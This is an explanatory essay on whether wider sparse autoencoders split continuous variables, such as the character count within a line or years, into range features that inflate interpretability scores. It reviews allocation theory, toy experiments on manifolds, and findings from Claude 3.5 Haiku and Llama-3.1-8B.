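# Does feature splitting in larger sparse autoencoders inflate interpretability scores for continuous variables?

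## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the claim about inflated scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. At every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the language model produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual hypothesis is that the model has more properties to represent than neurons, so it represents each property with a different combination of neurons. Researchers use SAEs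 to recover those combinations.

It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f(x), with one non-negative entry for each feature. A feature is one unit of the SAE: a direction in the space of activations, together with the rule for when it fires (some papers say "latent" or "atom"). The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in the list and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt vector x̂. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the loss that training minimises as

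$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S is typically the sum of the entries in f(x) or the number of nonzero entries, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to keep S low. Because of the penalty, typically under 1% of the features are active on any one input. The formula has no term for what the features mean or how they are ordered, so placing a feature for low values of some quantity next to a feature for slightly higher values does not reduce the loss.

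The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size, the dictionary width, in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical range.

The features have no labels, and there are too many to read by hand. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) summarises the usual practice: researchers have one language model write a short description of each feature, then test whether the description predicts when the feature fires on new text. This test gives each feature a score. Researchers use the scores to decide which descriptions to trust, and often use the average over many features to grade the whole dictionary.

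### Splitting into kinds and splitting a quantity

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, some features of the narrow one disappear and several more specific features take their place. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 features had a single feature that fired on base64 text. The one with 4,096 features had three, which together covered roughly the same text, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

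One of the three features responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature also makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, which seems odd in a random string. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the way the model's text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would usually have formed one token, so a digit standing alone is a sign that something else comes next. The third feature had no obvious rule at first, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ASCII (ordinary readable characters). An early clue was a token that decodes to six spaces.

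Splitting is most useful in a case like this, where the new features track real differences between letters and digits, and between strings that decode to readable text and strings that do not. The wider dictionary shows that the model draws these distinctions, which few people would have thought to look for. Even here, splitting has a drawback, because the general base64 feature is gone. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, remarks that one might naturally have expected the broad feature to survive alongside the narrow ones.

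Not every new feature in a larger SAE comes from splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a submission to the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, distinguishes features that restate information already in a smaller SAE from features that add information the smaller one did not capture, such as features for particular chemical elements.

When a feature tracks a quantity, splitting it need not reveal a difference in kind. Suppose a feature fires when a line of text is between 20 and 45 characters long so far, and a wider SAE replaces it with one feature for 20 to 32 characters and another for 33 to 45. The boundary has to fall somewhere, and the step from 32 to 33 is the same size as the step from 31 to 32. The boundary would be informative if the model did something new at 33 characters, but the existence of two features is no evidence that it does.

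Researchers have reported uninformative splits before, though mostly of a different kind. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes "over-splitting", in which SAEs divided a binary attribute into ten or more features, each firing on a small subset of examples with no clear shared meaning. Kim and colleagues call a split "incoherent" when the boundary between two features is arbitrary rather than conceptual, such as when two features fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. They add that evaluating each feature separately doesn't detect the problem, because each one looks fine in isolation.

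Splitting a quantity into ranges also creates arbitrary boundaries, but a range is easy to describe exactly, whereas an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms is not. For example, "fires at 20 to 32 characters" is short and could be perfectly accurate. This matters for scoring because a split that teaches a reader nothing new can still produce features with excellent descriptions.

### The vocabulary, with a character count as the example

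A continuous variable here is a quantity with ordered, graded values that the model represents, including finely stepped quantities such as counts and years. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more formal definition, in which a concept is a set of values with a distance between them, and a continuous concept is an interval. (The paper calls the whole concept a "feature", which can be confusing here.) The distance matters because it makes 33 closer to 32 than to 90, whereas a set of categories may have no such arrangement.

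The running example is the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a language model predicts line breaks, defines this count at each token and includes the token's own characters. If someone wraps the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our". The count is 20 after "seven" and 34 after "our". The next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42 with its space, so the line has to break. A model that predicts the break well needs something like this number, which isn't given explicitly in its input.

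Suppose we average the activation vectors for tokens at count 1, do the same at count 2, and continue to 150. Each average is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If the model represents the count smoothly, neighbouring counts give neighbouring points, and the points trace a curve. This curve is an example of a manifold, which here means the curve or surface that activations trace as a continuous variable changes. One quantity gives a curve, while colour, which varies in hue and lightness, can give a surface. Mathematicians define the word more strictly, and it is not settled whether real activations meet their definition. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their use of the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

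An SAE can cover such a curve with features that each fire on one stretch of it. This is called tiling, and a feature that fires on one range of the variable is called a range feature. The tiles usually overlap. For example, at a count of 40, a feature for 20 to 45 might be weakly active and a feature for 35 to 60 more strongly active. Together, the two strengths locate the count better than either could alone. In Bhalla and colleagues' definition, the features' joint activity encodes the position along the manifold.

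All the features that together represent one variable form a feature family. They need not tile the variable. A few features could all fire at every count, in proportions that change along the line, and they would still be a family, though none would be a range feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used the phrase earlier for a broad "parent" feature and its narrower "children" inside one SAE. A family of range features has no parent, and it may well have no member that corresponds to "character count" as such.

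The family of features and the curve describe the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, in their example, one can describe the model's estimate of the count either by listing which features are active and how strongly, or by giving a position on the curve.

### The claim and its four questions

The worry about inflated scores combines observations from separate papers. Michaud and colleagues doubt that tiling a manifold more finely improves interpretability, even where it lowers the loss. Kim and colleagues argue that scoring features one at a time misses an arbitrary split. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most evaluations grade a dictionary by averaging measurements of single features, with equal weight for each. Together, these observations suggest that a wide SAE could split one variable into many easily described pieces, score well on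 each, and get a high average even though no single piece represents the variable.

That is a chain of steps, and any of them could fail while the others hold. It helps to ask about them separately:

1. Does a larger dictionary make narrower features from one variable?
2. Do narrower features score higher?
3. Does the dictionary's average rise because it counts one variable many times?
4. Is the variable hidden as a result?

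Features that cover a narrower range of a continuous variable do not necessarily get higher interpretability scores. A narrower range may be easier to describe, but the scorer also has to place its edges correctly. A language model reading a passage needs more precision to apply "between 33 and 45 characters" than "somewhere in the middle of a long line". Which effect is larger depends on the test, particularly on which passages the scorer compares with those that activate the feature.

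The average is a separate matter again, because it can rise when no feature has improved. Let w be the share of the dictionary that belongs to the family. The average is then

$$\bar{s} = w\, s_{\text{family}} + (1-w)\, s_{\text{rest}}$$

In an invented example, a dictionary of 100 features has 2 for the character count, which score 0.80, and 98 others, which score 0.70, so the average is 0.702. A dictionary of 200 features has 40 for the count and 160 others, with the same scores as before. The average rises to 0.72 only because a larger share of the features represent the count. If range features score below the rest, increasing their share lowers the average. With a gap of 0.10 between range features and the rest, range features must take up an additional tenth of the dictionary to raise the average by 0.01. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is over 1,600 features. One character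 count seems unlikely to account for so many, so raising the average by that much would probably require a great many continuous variables, or a few that each take up an unusually large number of features.

A variable is hidden when someone who reads the features and their descriptions one by one would not discover that the model represents a single ordered quantity. It need not be lost, because, as Bhalla and colleagues observe, the features of an SAE that rebuilds the activations well must together preserve the geometry. It remains open whether the features organise that geometry in a way people can use. Scores may not change when a variable becomes hidden, and they can also rise while it stays easy to find. For example, a reader who saw ten descriptions like "20 to 45 characters into the line" and "35 to 60 characters into the line" together would recognise the variable, but would not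 recognise it from ten that read "text with line breaks".

Inflation means a rise in score without a matching gain in understanding of what the model represents. The term applies to a comparison, normally between a narrower and a wider dictionary for the same activations, so the rise could be inflation even if every description of every range feature were accurate. Zhang and Wang distinguish whether a feature has one coherent meaning, which is a property of that feature, from redundancy, which is a property of features taken together. Their ideal is one feature for each concept. This gives a standard for base64, but the standard for a character count is less clear, since one could count the whole variable as a single concept or every distinguishable value as its own.

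The word "matching" in the definition is hard to apply because understanding has no agreed unit. The judgement has to rest on what a reader could say about the model from the wider dictionary but not from the narrower one. In the base64 case, the reader learns that the model separates strings that encode readable text from those that do not. If scores rose with that split, the rise was matched by a gain in understanding. Splitting the character-count feature in two may also tell a reader something. A model that has to decide whether a seven-letter word fits needs to know the count to within a few characters, and narrower ranges could be a sign of that precision. They could also be a product of the extra width. Telling these apart requires evidence about how precisely the model represents the count, which a per-feature score does not measure.

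## Why a larger dictionary may divide a continuous variable into ranges

The loss has no term for meaning, so a wider dictionary will divide the character count into more ranges only if doing so lowers the loss or is a side effect of another change that does. Michaud and colleagues offer a way to work out when dividing a variable lowers the loss. They treat a dictionary's features as a limited supply that training distributes among all the properties the language model represents.

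### Sharing out a fixed number of features

Suppose that each activation vector is the sum of a few properties from a very long list. Some properties are discrete, meaning that they are either present or absent, such as whether the text is base64. Others are continuous, such as the character count, and trace a manifold instead of lying along a single direction. (The paper calls the properties "features" and the SAE's units "latents".) Property i is present on a share pᵢ of the tokens. If the SAE gives it nᵢ features, some loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) remains whenever the property is present, counting both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Averaged over all tokens, the loss is

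$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where N is the dictionary width. The best dictionary of that width is the one whose allocation makes the first sum smallest.

Adding the losses this way works only if the properties do not interfere. Michaud and colleagues assume, "for the sake of expedience", that each feature responds to a single property and that different properties occupy perpendicular subspaces (a subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin). Real activations are unlikely to satisfy this, because a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions and a language model probably represents far more properties than that.

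A discrete property needs only one feature. Its loss is 1 without a feature and falls to the sparsity penalty λ with one, because the SAE then reconstructs the property perfectly. A second feature would not lower the loss further. If every property were discrete, the N features would represent the N most common properties, and a larger dictionary would add features for less common ones.

A manifold is different because the loss can keep falling. A range feature for 20 to 45 characters rebuilds every count in that range from one direction, scaled up or down. The curve bends, so the direction fits the middle of the range better than the ends, and two narrower features would fit better than one. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the loss on a manifold falls as a power of the number of features, and that the frequencies of the properties, ranked from the most common, fall as a power of the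 rank:

$$L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}, \qquad p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

A large α means that properties further down the list quickly become very rare. If β is small, each extra feature on a manifold lowers the loss only a little, but the loss keeps falling even after many features have been added. At β = 0.05, for example, every doubling of the number of features lowers the loss on that manifold by about 3%.

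At the best allocation, one more feature would lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it went, since otherwise it would pay to move a feature from one property to another. For property i that amount is roughly pᵢ times the slope of L at nᵢ. Setting these amounts equal gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

What happens as the dictionary grows depends on which exponent is larger. When α is below β, most features go to the long tail of rarer properties. The number of properties with at least one feature, D(N), then grows in proportion to N. When β is below α, the most common properties keep a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it becomes, and discovery falls behind:

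$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide has features for only about five times as many properties. About a third of all the features represent the most common property.

This derivation assumes that every property is a manifold with the same loss curve, which isn't realistic. Michaud and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation in which only the most common property was a manifold and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a simulated SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million properties, so about 97 million features went to the manifold. The three-millionth most common property occurs about five billion times less often than the most common one, so a tiny improvement in representing the common property lowers the loss more than adding a feature for the rare one.

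Few continuous variables are likely to be that common. The character count is a better candidate than most because it has a value at every token, although representing it may be of little use to a model in text without regular line breaks. A year matters only where the text mentions a date.

### Circles, spheres and shells

The size of β depends on the shape of the manifold. To measure it, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from one artificial shape at a time, starting with a circle. For the circle, they used a ReLU encoder, which sets negative entries to zero, and penalized the sum of the entries. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into arcs, with each feature firing on one arc, and SAEs with more features had narrower arcs. The loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of features, although the extra features lowered it only slightly.

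Geometry explains both the gain and its small size. If the features are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the hardest points to rebuild are those halfway between two neighbours. Rebuilding one exactly takes a total activation of 1.41 with four features, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The minimum is 1.00, for a point lying exactly on a feature's direction. The penalty is proportional to this total, so finer arcs lower the loss. But tripling the features from 8 to 24 cuts the excess over 1.00 to about a ninth, which leaves very little room for further reduction. In the model, this corresponds to a β of about 2.

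On higher-dimensional spheres, by contrast, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 features, and Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8. A high-dimensional surface has many more directions to cover, so each new feature covers a smaller part of it. A character count is a single quantity and traces a curve, so the circle is the closer comparison. But a curve that winds through many dimensions would take more features than a circle, and Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how such "ripples" would affect the result.

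All the points on these circles and spheres lie at the same distance from the centre. In a language model that distance could vary, because a property can be present with more or less intensity. Michaud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on thick shells, with distances from 0.5 to 2. As the number of features grew, the loss levelled off at only about two features per dimension of the subspace, or about four for a shape in a plane. These SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with two features per axis, one for each direction, because a feature's activation can't be negative. The result was the same with a JumpReLU encoder, which sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

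This result is strong evidence against the idea that manifolds must fill a dictionary with range features. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity the more realistic case because earlier work had observed it in a language model. They call the result "probably the strongest argument" against the pathological regime.

The way an encoder works may explain the result. Suppose a feature fires when the distance from the centre, multiplied by the cosine of the angle to the feature's direction, exceeds 0.4. It then fires within about 37 degrees of its direction at a distance of 0.5, and within about 78 degrees at a distance of 2. The range widens with intensity, and changing the threshold doesn't prevent this.

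If this explanation is right, the result may not hold for every kind of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. Doubling the intensity of a property roughly doubles the entries of all the features that respond to it, so their order stays the same and their ranges could be independent of intensity. Michaud and colleagues tested shells only with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, so it is still unknown whether a TopK SAE would tile one.

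### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues say they do not know whether real SAEs are in the regime where features pile up on common manifolds. To find out, they would need the true frequencies of the model's properties, which determine α, and the true shapes of its manifolds, which determine β.

Michaud and colleagues tentatively estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They rank a dictionary's features by how often they fire and measure how fast the frequency falls between the 100th and 10,000th features. The exponent is −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They write that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each feature stood for one property. This seems to leave out the 1 in the exponent 1 + α. With the 1 included, α would be negative, and the model would predict that discovery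 keeps up with width. They also doubt that features and properties match one to one, partly because of tiling, since an SAE that splits a common property into many rarer features flattens the measured frequency curve.

Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, takes α from the rate at which language models improve with size. This gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. Both values are above the β of 0.05 for hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, which would put SAEs in the pathological regime. On shells, the loss levels off so quickly that β is effectively infinite, so SAEs would be outside that regime with either value of α. The uncertainty about α therefore matters less than whether the intensity of a property varies and how the encoder handles that variation.

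Dense tiling should also be detectable in a trained dictionary, because features for neighbouring stretches of a manifold point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs from one layer and found few. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means the same direction), but in the dictionary they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the features paired with them fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold there and the sparsity penalty then stopped one feature in each pair from firing.

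This is evidence against very dense tiling, but moderate tiling could easily go unnoticed. On a circle, a cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, so a family would need about 26 evenly spaced features for neighbours to be that close. In a family of ten, neighbours would have a cosine of about 0.81 and would not stand out. An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 did have a meaningful fraction of features with very close neighbours, but these could be plain duplicates, since a penalty on the sum of the entries does little to discourage duplication.

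The rate at which reconstruction improves with width is a more indirect clue. In the allocation model, the total loss falls as N to the power −α when the discovery of new properties keeps up with width, and as N to the power −β when tiling dominates. α depends on how often properties occur, and β depends on the geometry of the manifolds. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the rate separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted its rate, and explained variation that the layer's depth alone did not reliably explain. They also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds, where the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways a point can move along the manifold) governed how fast reconstruction improved with width, and curvature governed the error that remained at the largest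 width.

The tiling regime would produce a rate that depends on geometry. But Zaher and colleagues measure the geometry of all the activations at a layer together, and that geometry also depends on how many properties tend to occur at once. Their synthetic results are easier to apply to a single variable, and they support the contrast between circles and high-dimensional spheres, in which the number of dimensions determines how long extra features remain useful.

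### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model counts the features that a variable receives, but it does not describe how they divide the work. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the most compact, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features G rebuilds every point on the manifold to within some error ε:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

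Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its activation. The group may have at most as many features as the subspace containing the manifold has dimensions. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle locates any point on it, but it lies in a plane, so its group may have two features. A character count captured this way would have no range features.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain a group of features that spans exactly the right subspace, and the cosine between any two features in the group must be low (below 0.2 for a three-dimensional subspace). The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing features. Neighbouring range features in a finely tiled dictionary would be too similar to meet the cosine condition, so the theorem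 applies only where dense tiling has not occurred. It shows that capture is possible, but not that training leads to it.

In the theory, width matters when an SAE has more features for a manifold than the subspace has dimensions. The SAE can then use different features for different stretches of the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering if the stretches hardly overlap. For example, one feature would fire at a count of 40, and a different one would have replaced it by 60. A longer curve would need more features.

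In dilution, several features fire at every value of the variable, and the active set changes gradually. For example, five features might be active at a count of 40, and three of those five might be active at 50, along with two new ones. Several features cover each range of values when one could be enough, and the family often has ten times as many features as the subspace requires.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling and can both reconstruct the activations well, but they could affect interpretability scores differently. Shattering produces features with clear limits, which suit a description like "20 to 32 characters into the line". Diluted features overlap heavily, and some may fire on more than one part of the manifold, so short descriptions may fit them less well. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability because examining a single feature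 doesn't reveal how the family is organised. They also judge that trained SAEs for a Llama language model show dilution.

They tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. They made six versions of each of eight types of manifold (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed the resulting 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these points, varying the number of active features, k, from 3 to 25. To test for capture, they selected the few features whose directions best fitted a shape and measured how well those features alone could reconstruct it.

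The SAE captured the shapes best when k, the number of active features, was about 4, and did worse on either side. At lower values, it spread each shape across features it also used for other shapes. At high values, many redundant features fired on each point. The best value is surprisingly low, because a circle needs two features and a torus needs four, so capturing four shapes at once should take around ten. A separate analysis of which features fired together gave the clearest groups at a k of about 8 to 16, which is closer to that estimate.

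Every run used a dictionary of 512 features, so the experiment tests sparsity and doesn't show that widening a dictionary moves it from capture to dilution. It does give a small hint about width. Capturing all 48 shapes would take roughly 130 features, about a quarter of those available, and some SAEs still captured them, so spare features alone do not force tiling. In real dictionaries, if a wider SAE also has more features active on each token, either change could cause the extra ranges.

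### Whether the usual loss favours splitting

Bhalla and colleagues leave open why training would produce a fragmented arrangement when a compact one exists. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue, partly from geometry, that the usual loss is lower for the fragmented one.

The geometric part concerns an SAE that may use only k features at once on a property filling d dimensions, with k smaller than d. Suppose the property has intensity t and the SAE must rebuild every point to within an error ε. The number of features required is then at least

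$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where C doesn't depend on the error. If only one feature may fire at a time, halving the error doubles this bound in a plane and quadruples it in three dimensions. If d features may fire together, d features are enough for perfect reconstruction, and the pressure to split disappears.

The second part of the argument examines whether an SAE with a penalty on the sum of its activations would use d features at once, as it is free to do. Take a point at distance 1 from the centre of a plane, halfway between two perpendicular features. Dalili and Mahdavi define the loss as half the squared error plus λ times the total activation. With λ = 0.1, the best activations for the two features are about 0.61 each, which gives a loss of 0.131. A single feature pointing straight at the point would fire at 0.90 and give a loss of 0.095. The penalty is larger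 with two features because two sides of a square are together longer than its diagonal. Adding a diagonal feature therefore lowers the loss, even though the original two already span the plane.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. If a dictionary contains a perfect set of axes for the property and at least one unused feature, turning the unused feature towards the diagonal eventually lowers the loss, so the perfect axes are not the best solution. They then argue, without stating it as a separate theorem, that the same reasoning applies repeatedly until every direction has a feature within an angle of about λ/t. The number of features would then be of the order of (t/λ)^(d − 1). If λ is a tenth of t, this is around ten features in a plane and around ten thousand in five dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

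The proof assumes that λ is small compared with t and that each property appears alone, without noise, at a fixed intensity, and equally often in every direction of its subspace. It also gives every input the best possible activations, whereas a real SAE computes its activations with a trained encoder. The calculated loss is therefore a lower limit on an SAE's loss, and a trained SAE may not get close to it.

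The result also does not show that training will leave the axes once it has found them. The loss stays exactly the same as the unused feature begins to turn, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The loss falls only after the feature has turned far enough to fire. Training might reach a fragmented solution from another starting point, but the proof does not analyze training.

Dalili and Mahdavi's most important assumption for a character count is that a property's directions fill at least a patch of the sphere inside its subspace. This assumption makes the number of features grow exponentially with d. A single quantity traces only a curve, which leaves most of the directions unused. The number of features needed to cover a curve at a given spacing depends on the curve's length, not on how many dimensions it passes through. Features that point straight at the data should still be preferred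 on a curve, but their number should not grow exponentially with d.

The fixed intensity seems less essential to the proof, because a diagonal feature reduces the penalty at any distance from the centre. Yet Michaud and colleagues' SAEs stopped tiling when the distance varied. The two results are compatible if range features would lower the loss at every intensity but an encoder with a single fixed threshold cannot produce them.

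Dalili and Mahdavi also trained dictionaries of 256 features on a circle, a sphere and a helix, with 5% noise. All five standard types of SAE, including TopK and JumpReLU, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of features with nearly parallel directions. Their own SAE, which assigns a block of directions to each property, covered each shape with one block. The standard dictionaries had nothing else to represent, so they could use hundreds of features on one shape without leaving out other properties. A dictionary trained on a language model has many other properties to represent with its limited number of features.

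Splitting can also occur when the data do not lie along a curve. In 2024, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* gave a simple example of over-splitting using a mixture of Gaussians (round clouds of points). An SAE can divide one cloud among several features even when the whole cloud represents a single value of an attribute. The extra features can fit the spread within the cloud, whether or not that spread is meaningful.

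### When more width produces more ranges

Dividing a variable into ranges helps a larger dictionary only if the variable's direction changes with its value. If a model represented the character count in a line by a single direction whose strength grew with the count, one feature could track the count with its activation, and more features would not help. When the direction does change, dividing the variable also requires more features than its subspace has dimensions, and an encoder that can confine a feature to one range. Training must also favor using few features or little total activation at each point, since otherwise using the same group of features across the whole range would work equally well.

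Under those conditions, another range feature is worthwhile if its saving, multiplied by how often the variable occurs, exceeds the gain from representing the most common property that still has no feature. As a dictionary grows, that property becomes rarer, so the gain from representing it is easier to exceed. The allocation model therefore predicts that a larger dictionary will divide a common continuous variable into more ranges, even if most of the added features represent new properties.

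For a variable shaped like a circle, the geometry of evenly spaced features gives β = 2. If we assume that α = 0.5 and that all the other properties are discrete, the number of ranges grows roughly with the square root of the dictionary width. A dictionary of 262,144 features is 16 times as wide as one of 16,384, so a variable with ten ranges in the smaller dictionary would have about forty in the larger. Each range would be about a quarter as wide, and the variable's share of the dictionary would be about a quarter of what it was.

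The real numbers could be quite different, since α is uncertain and few variables are perfect circles. But on this estimate, a single quantity can split into ever narrower ranges while its weight in the dictionary's average shrinks. That weight would grow only if the loss fell so slowly that β was below α, which happened in the toy experiments only on hollow surfaces of many dimensions.

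## Range features in language models and what one of them reveals

The most thoroughly studied range features are in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ten of its features cover the number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues found them while studying how the model places line breaks. They also looked for the same family of features in dictionaries of other sizes, which directly tests the prediction that a wider dictionary divides a common variable into more ranges.

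### Ten features for a character count

Gurnee and colleagues made their test passages by removing every line break from ordinary prose and inserting new ones at a fixed maximum width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. The text never states the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

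Their dictionary has 10 million features and comes from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reads several layers of a model at once. They found the first range features while tracing a single prediction. The prompt was a passage with lines of up to 50 characters, and its last line ended at 42 characters with the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line has to break first. On the word "called", two of the active features seemed to respond to position in the line, one to character counts of 35 to 55 and the other to counts of 45 to 65.

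To find the other range features, the researchers averaged each feature's activation at every count and looked for features whose averages changed smoothly and varied widely between counts. Ten features qualified. At most counts two of them are active, one weakening as the next strengthens. The ranges widen along the line, so a feature for the end of a long line covers many more counts than one for the beginning.

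When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors at each of the 150 character counts, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the entries in the activation vector, still reached an R² of 0.985 for the count (1 would be perfect). Such a probe can do well on a curve that advances steadily in one direction while bending in the others. The high R² therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count as a distance along one direction, which one feature would be enough to capture.

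Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone. The average at each count was close to the original curve, with slight kinks where the curve passes a feature's direction.

Two interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Erasing the subspace's leading dimensions from one early layer made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had no large effect elsewhere. The second intervention kept the aluminum prompt but replaced the part of the activations that represents the count with the average for a different count. Changing only those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

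Both interventions act on the whole subspace, so they are evidence that the model uses the curve, but not that it treats counts of 35 to 55 as a unit. The next step of the computation suggests that it doesn't. Some attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) compare the count with the width of earlier lines. They rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which produces a strong match when the end of the line is near. The same rotation works for any line width, so no range gets special treatment.

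Chaudhari reports a related result in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*. A small model trained to break lines at one fixed width began to predict breaks accurately at about the time an ordered curve for the character count emerged.

The probes also indicate how precisely Haiku represents the count. After the layer where the linear probe did well, probes trained to pick out the exact count had a typical error of five characters, and the estimate becomes more precise in later layers. Range features about 20 characters wide are therefore not drastically coarser than the model's own estimate, especially since most counts fall within two of them. Features for ranges of two or three characters at this layer would separate counts that the model itself distinguishes poorly.

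### The same ranges in three dictionaries

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening. They call this division of the count "in some sense canonical" and hypothesize that the start of the line anchors it, because no count can fall below the first one. They conclude that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues warned about does not happen for this variable.

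Some splitting did occur, but it followed a different variable. Three features all fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One does so in lines of any width, another fires more in passages with long lines, and the third fires more on tokens close to the end of the line. These splits add conditions to a range without narrowing it. They also show that the model combines the character count with the line width, which it must do to place a line break.

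For the character count, the answer to the first of the four questions is mostly no. Under the square-root estimate for a circle, the number of ranges would double with every fourfold increase in dictionary width, and there is no sign of such growth here. This is one variable in one model, but it has a value at every token, and the allocation model predicts that a larger dictionary will divide that kind of variable.

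Varying intensity could explain the result. In Gurnee and colleagues' account, an activation's position along the curve represents the model's estimate of the count, and its distance from the centre represents the model's confidence in that estimate. When the distance varied, Michaud and colleagues' SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. That would be 12 features for a six-dimensional subspace, close to ten. The match may well be a coincidence, because those SAEs had probably learned pairs of opposite axes, while Haiku's features cover overlapping stretches of a curve. A simpler explanation is that the curve bends little over a few characters, so making the ranges much narrower would barely improve the reconstruction.

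### Years and other variables in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied more variables and more kinds of SAE, all at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They trained five types: the standard SAE, which penalizes the sum of its activations, JumpReLU, TopK, and two types related to TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features. They controlled the standard SAE's sparsity through the strength of its penalty and trained the other types with a target of 64, 128 or 256 active features per token.

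For most variables, they wrote a template and changed one value in it, such as the number in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". For the others, they used existing texts that differed in length or formality. They then tested for capture as they had on their artificial data, adding features one at a time. On average, the share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so they judge that these SAEs show dilution.

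The features for years are the most useful example for scoring. Among the ten strongest features in each SAE, some carried information about the decade, while others followed the last digit. A last-digit feature might respond to 1947, 1957 and 1967 but not to the years between them. It is not a range feature, but it belongs to the same family because it picks out a single year when combined with a decade feature.

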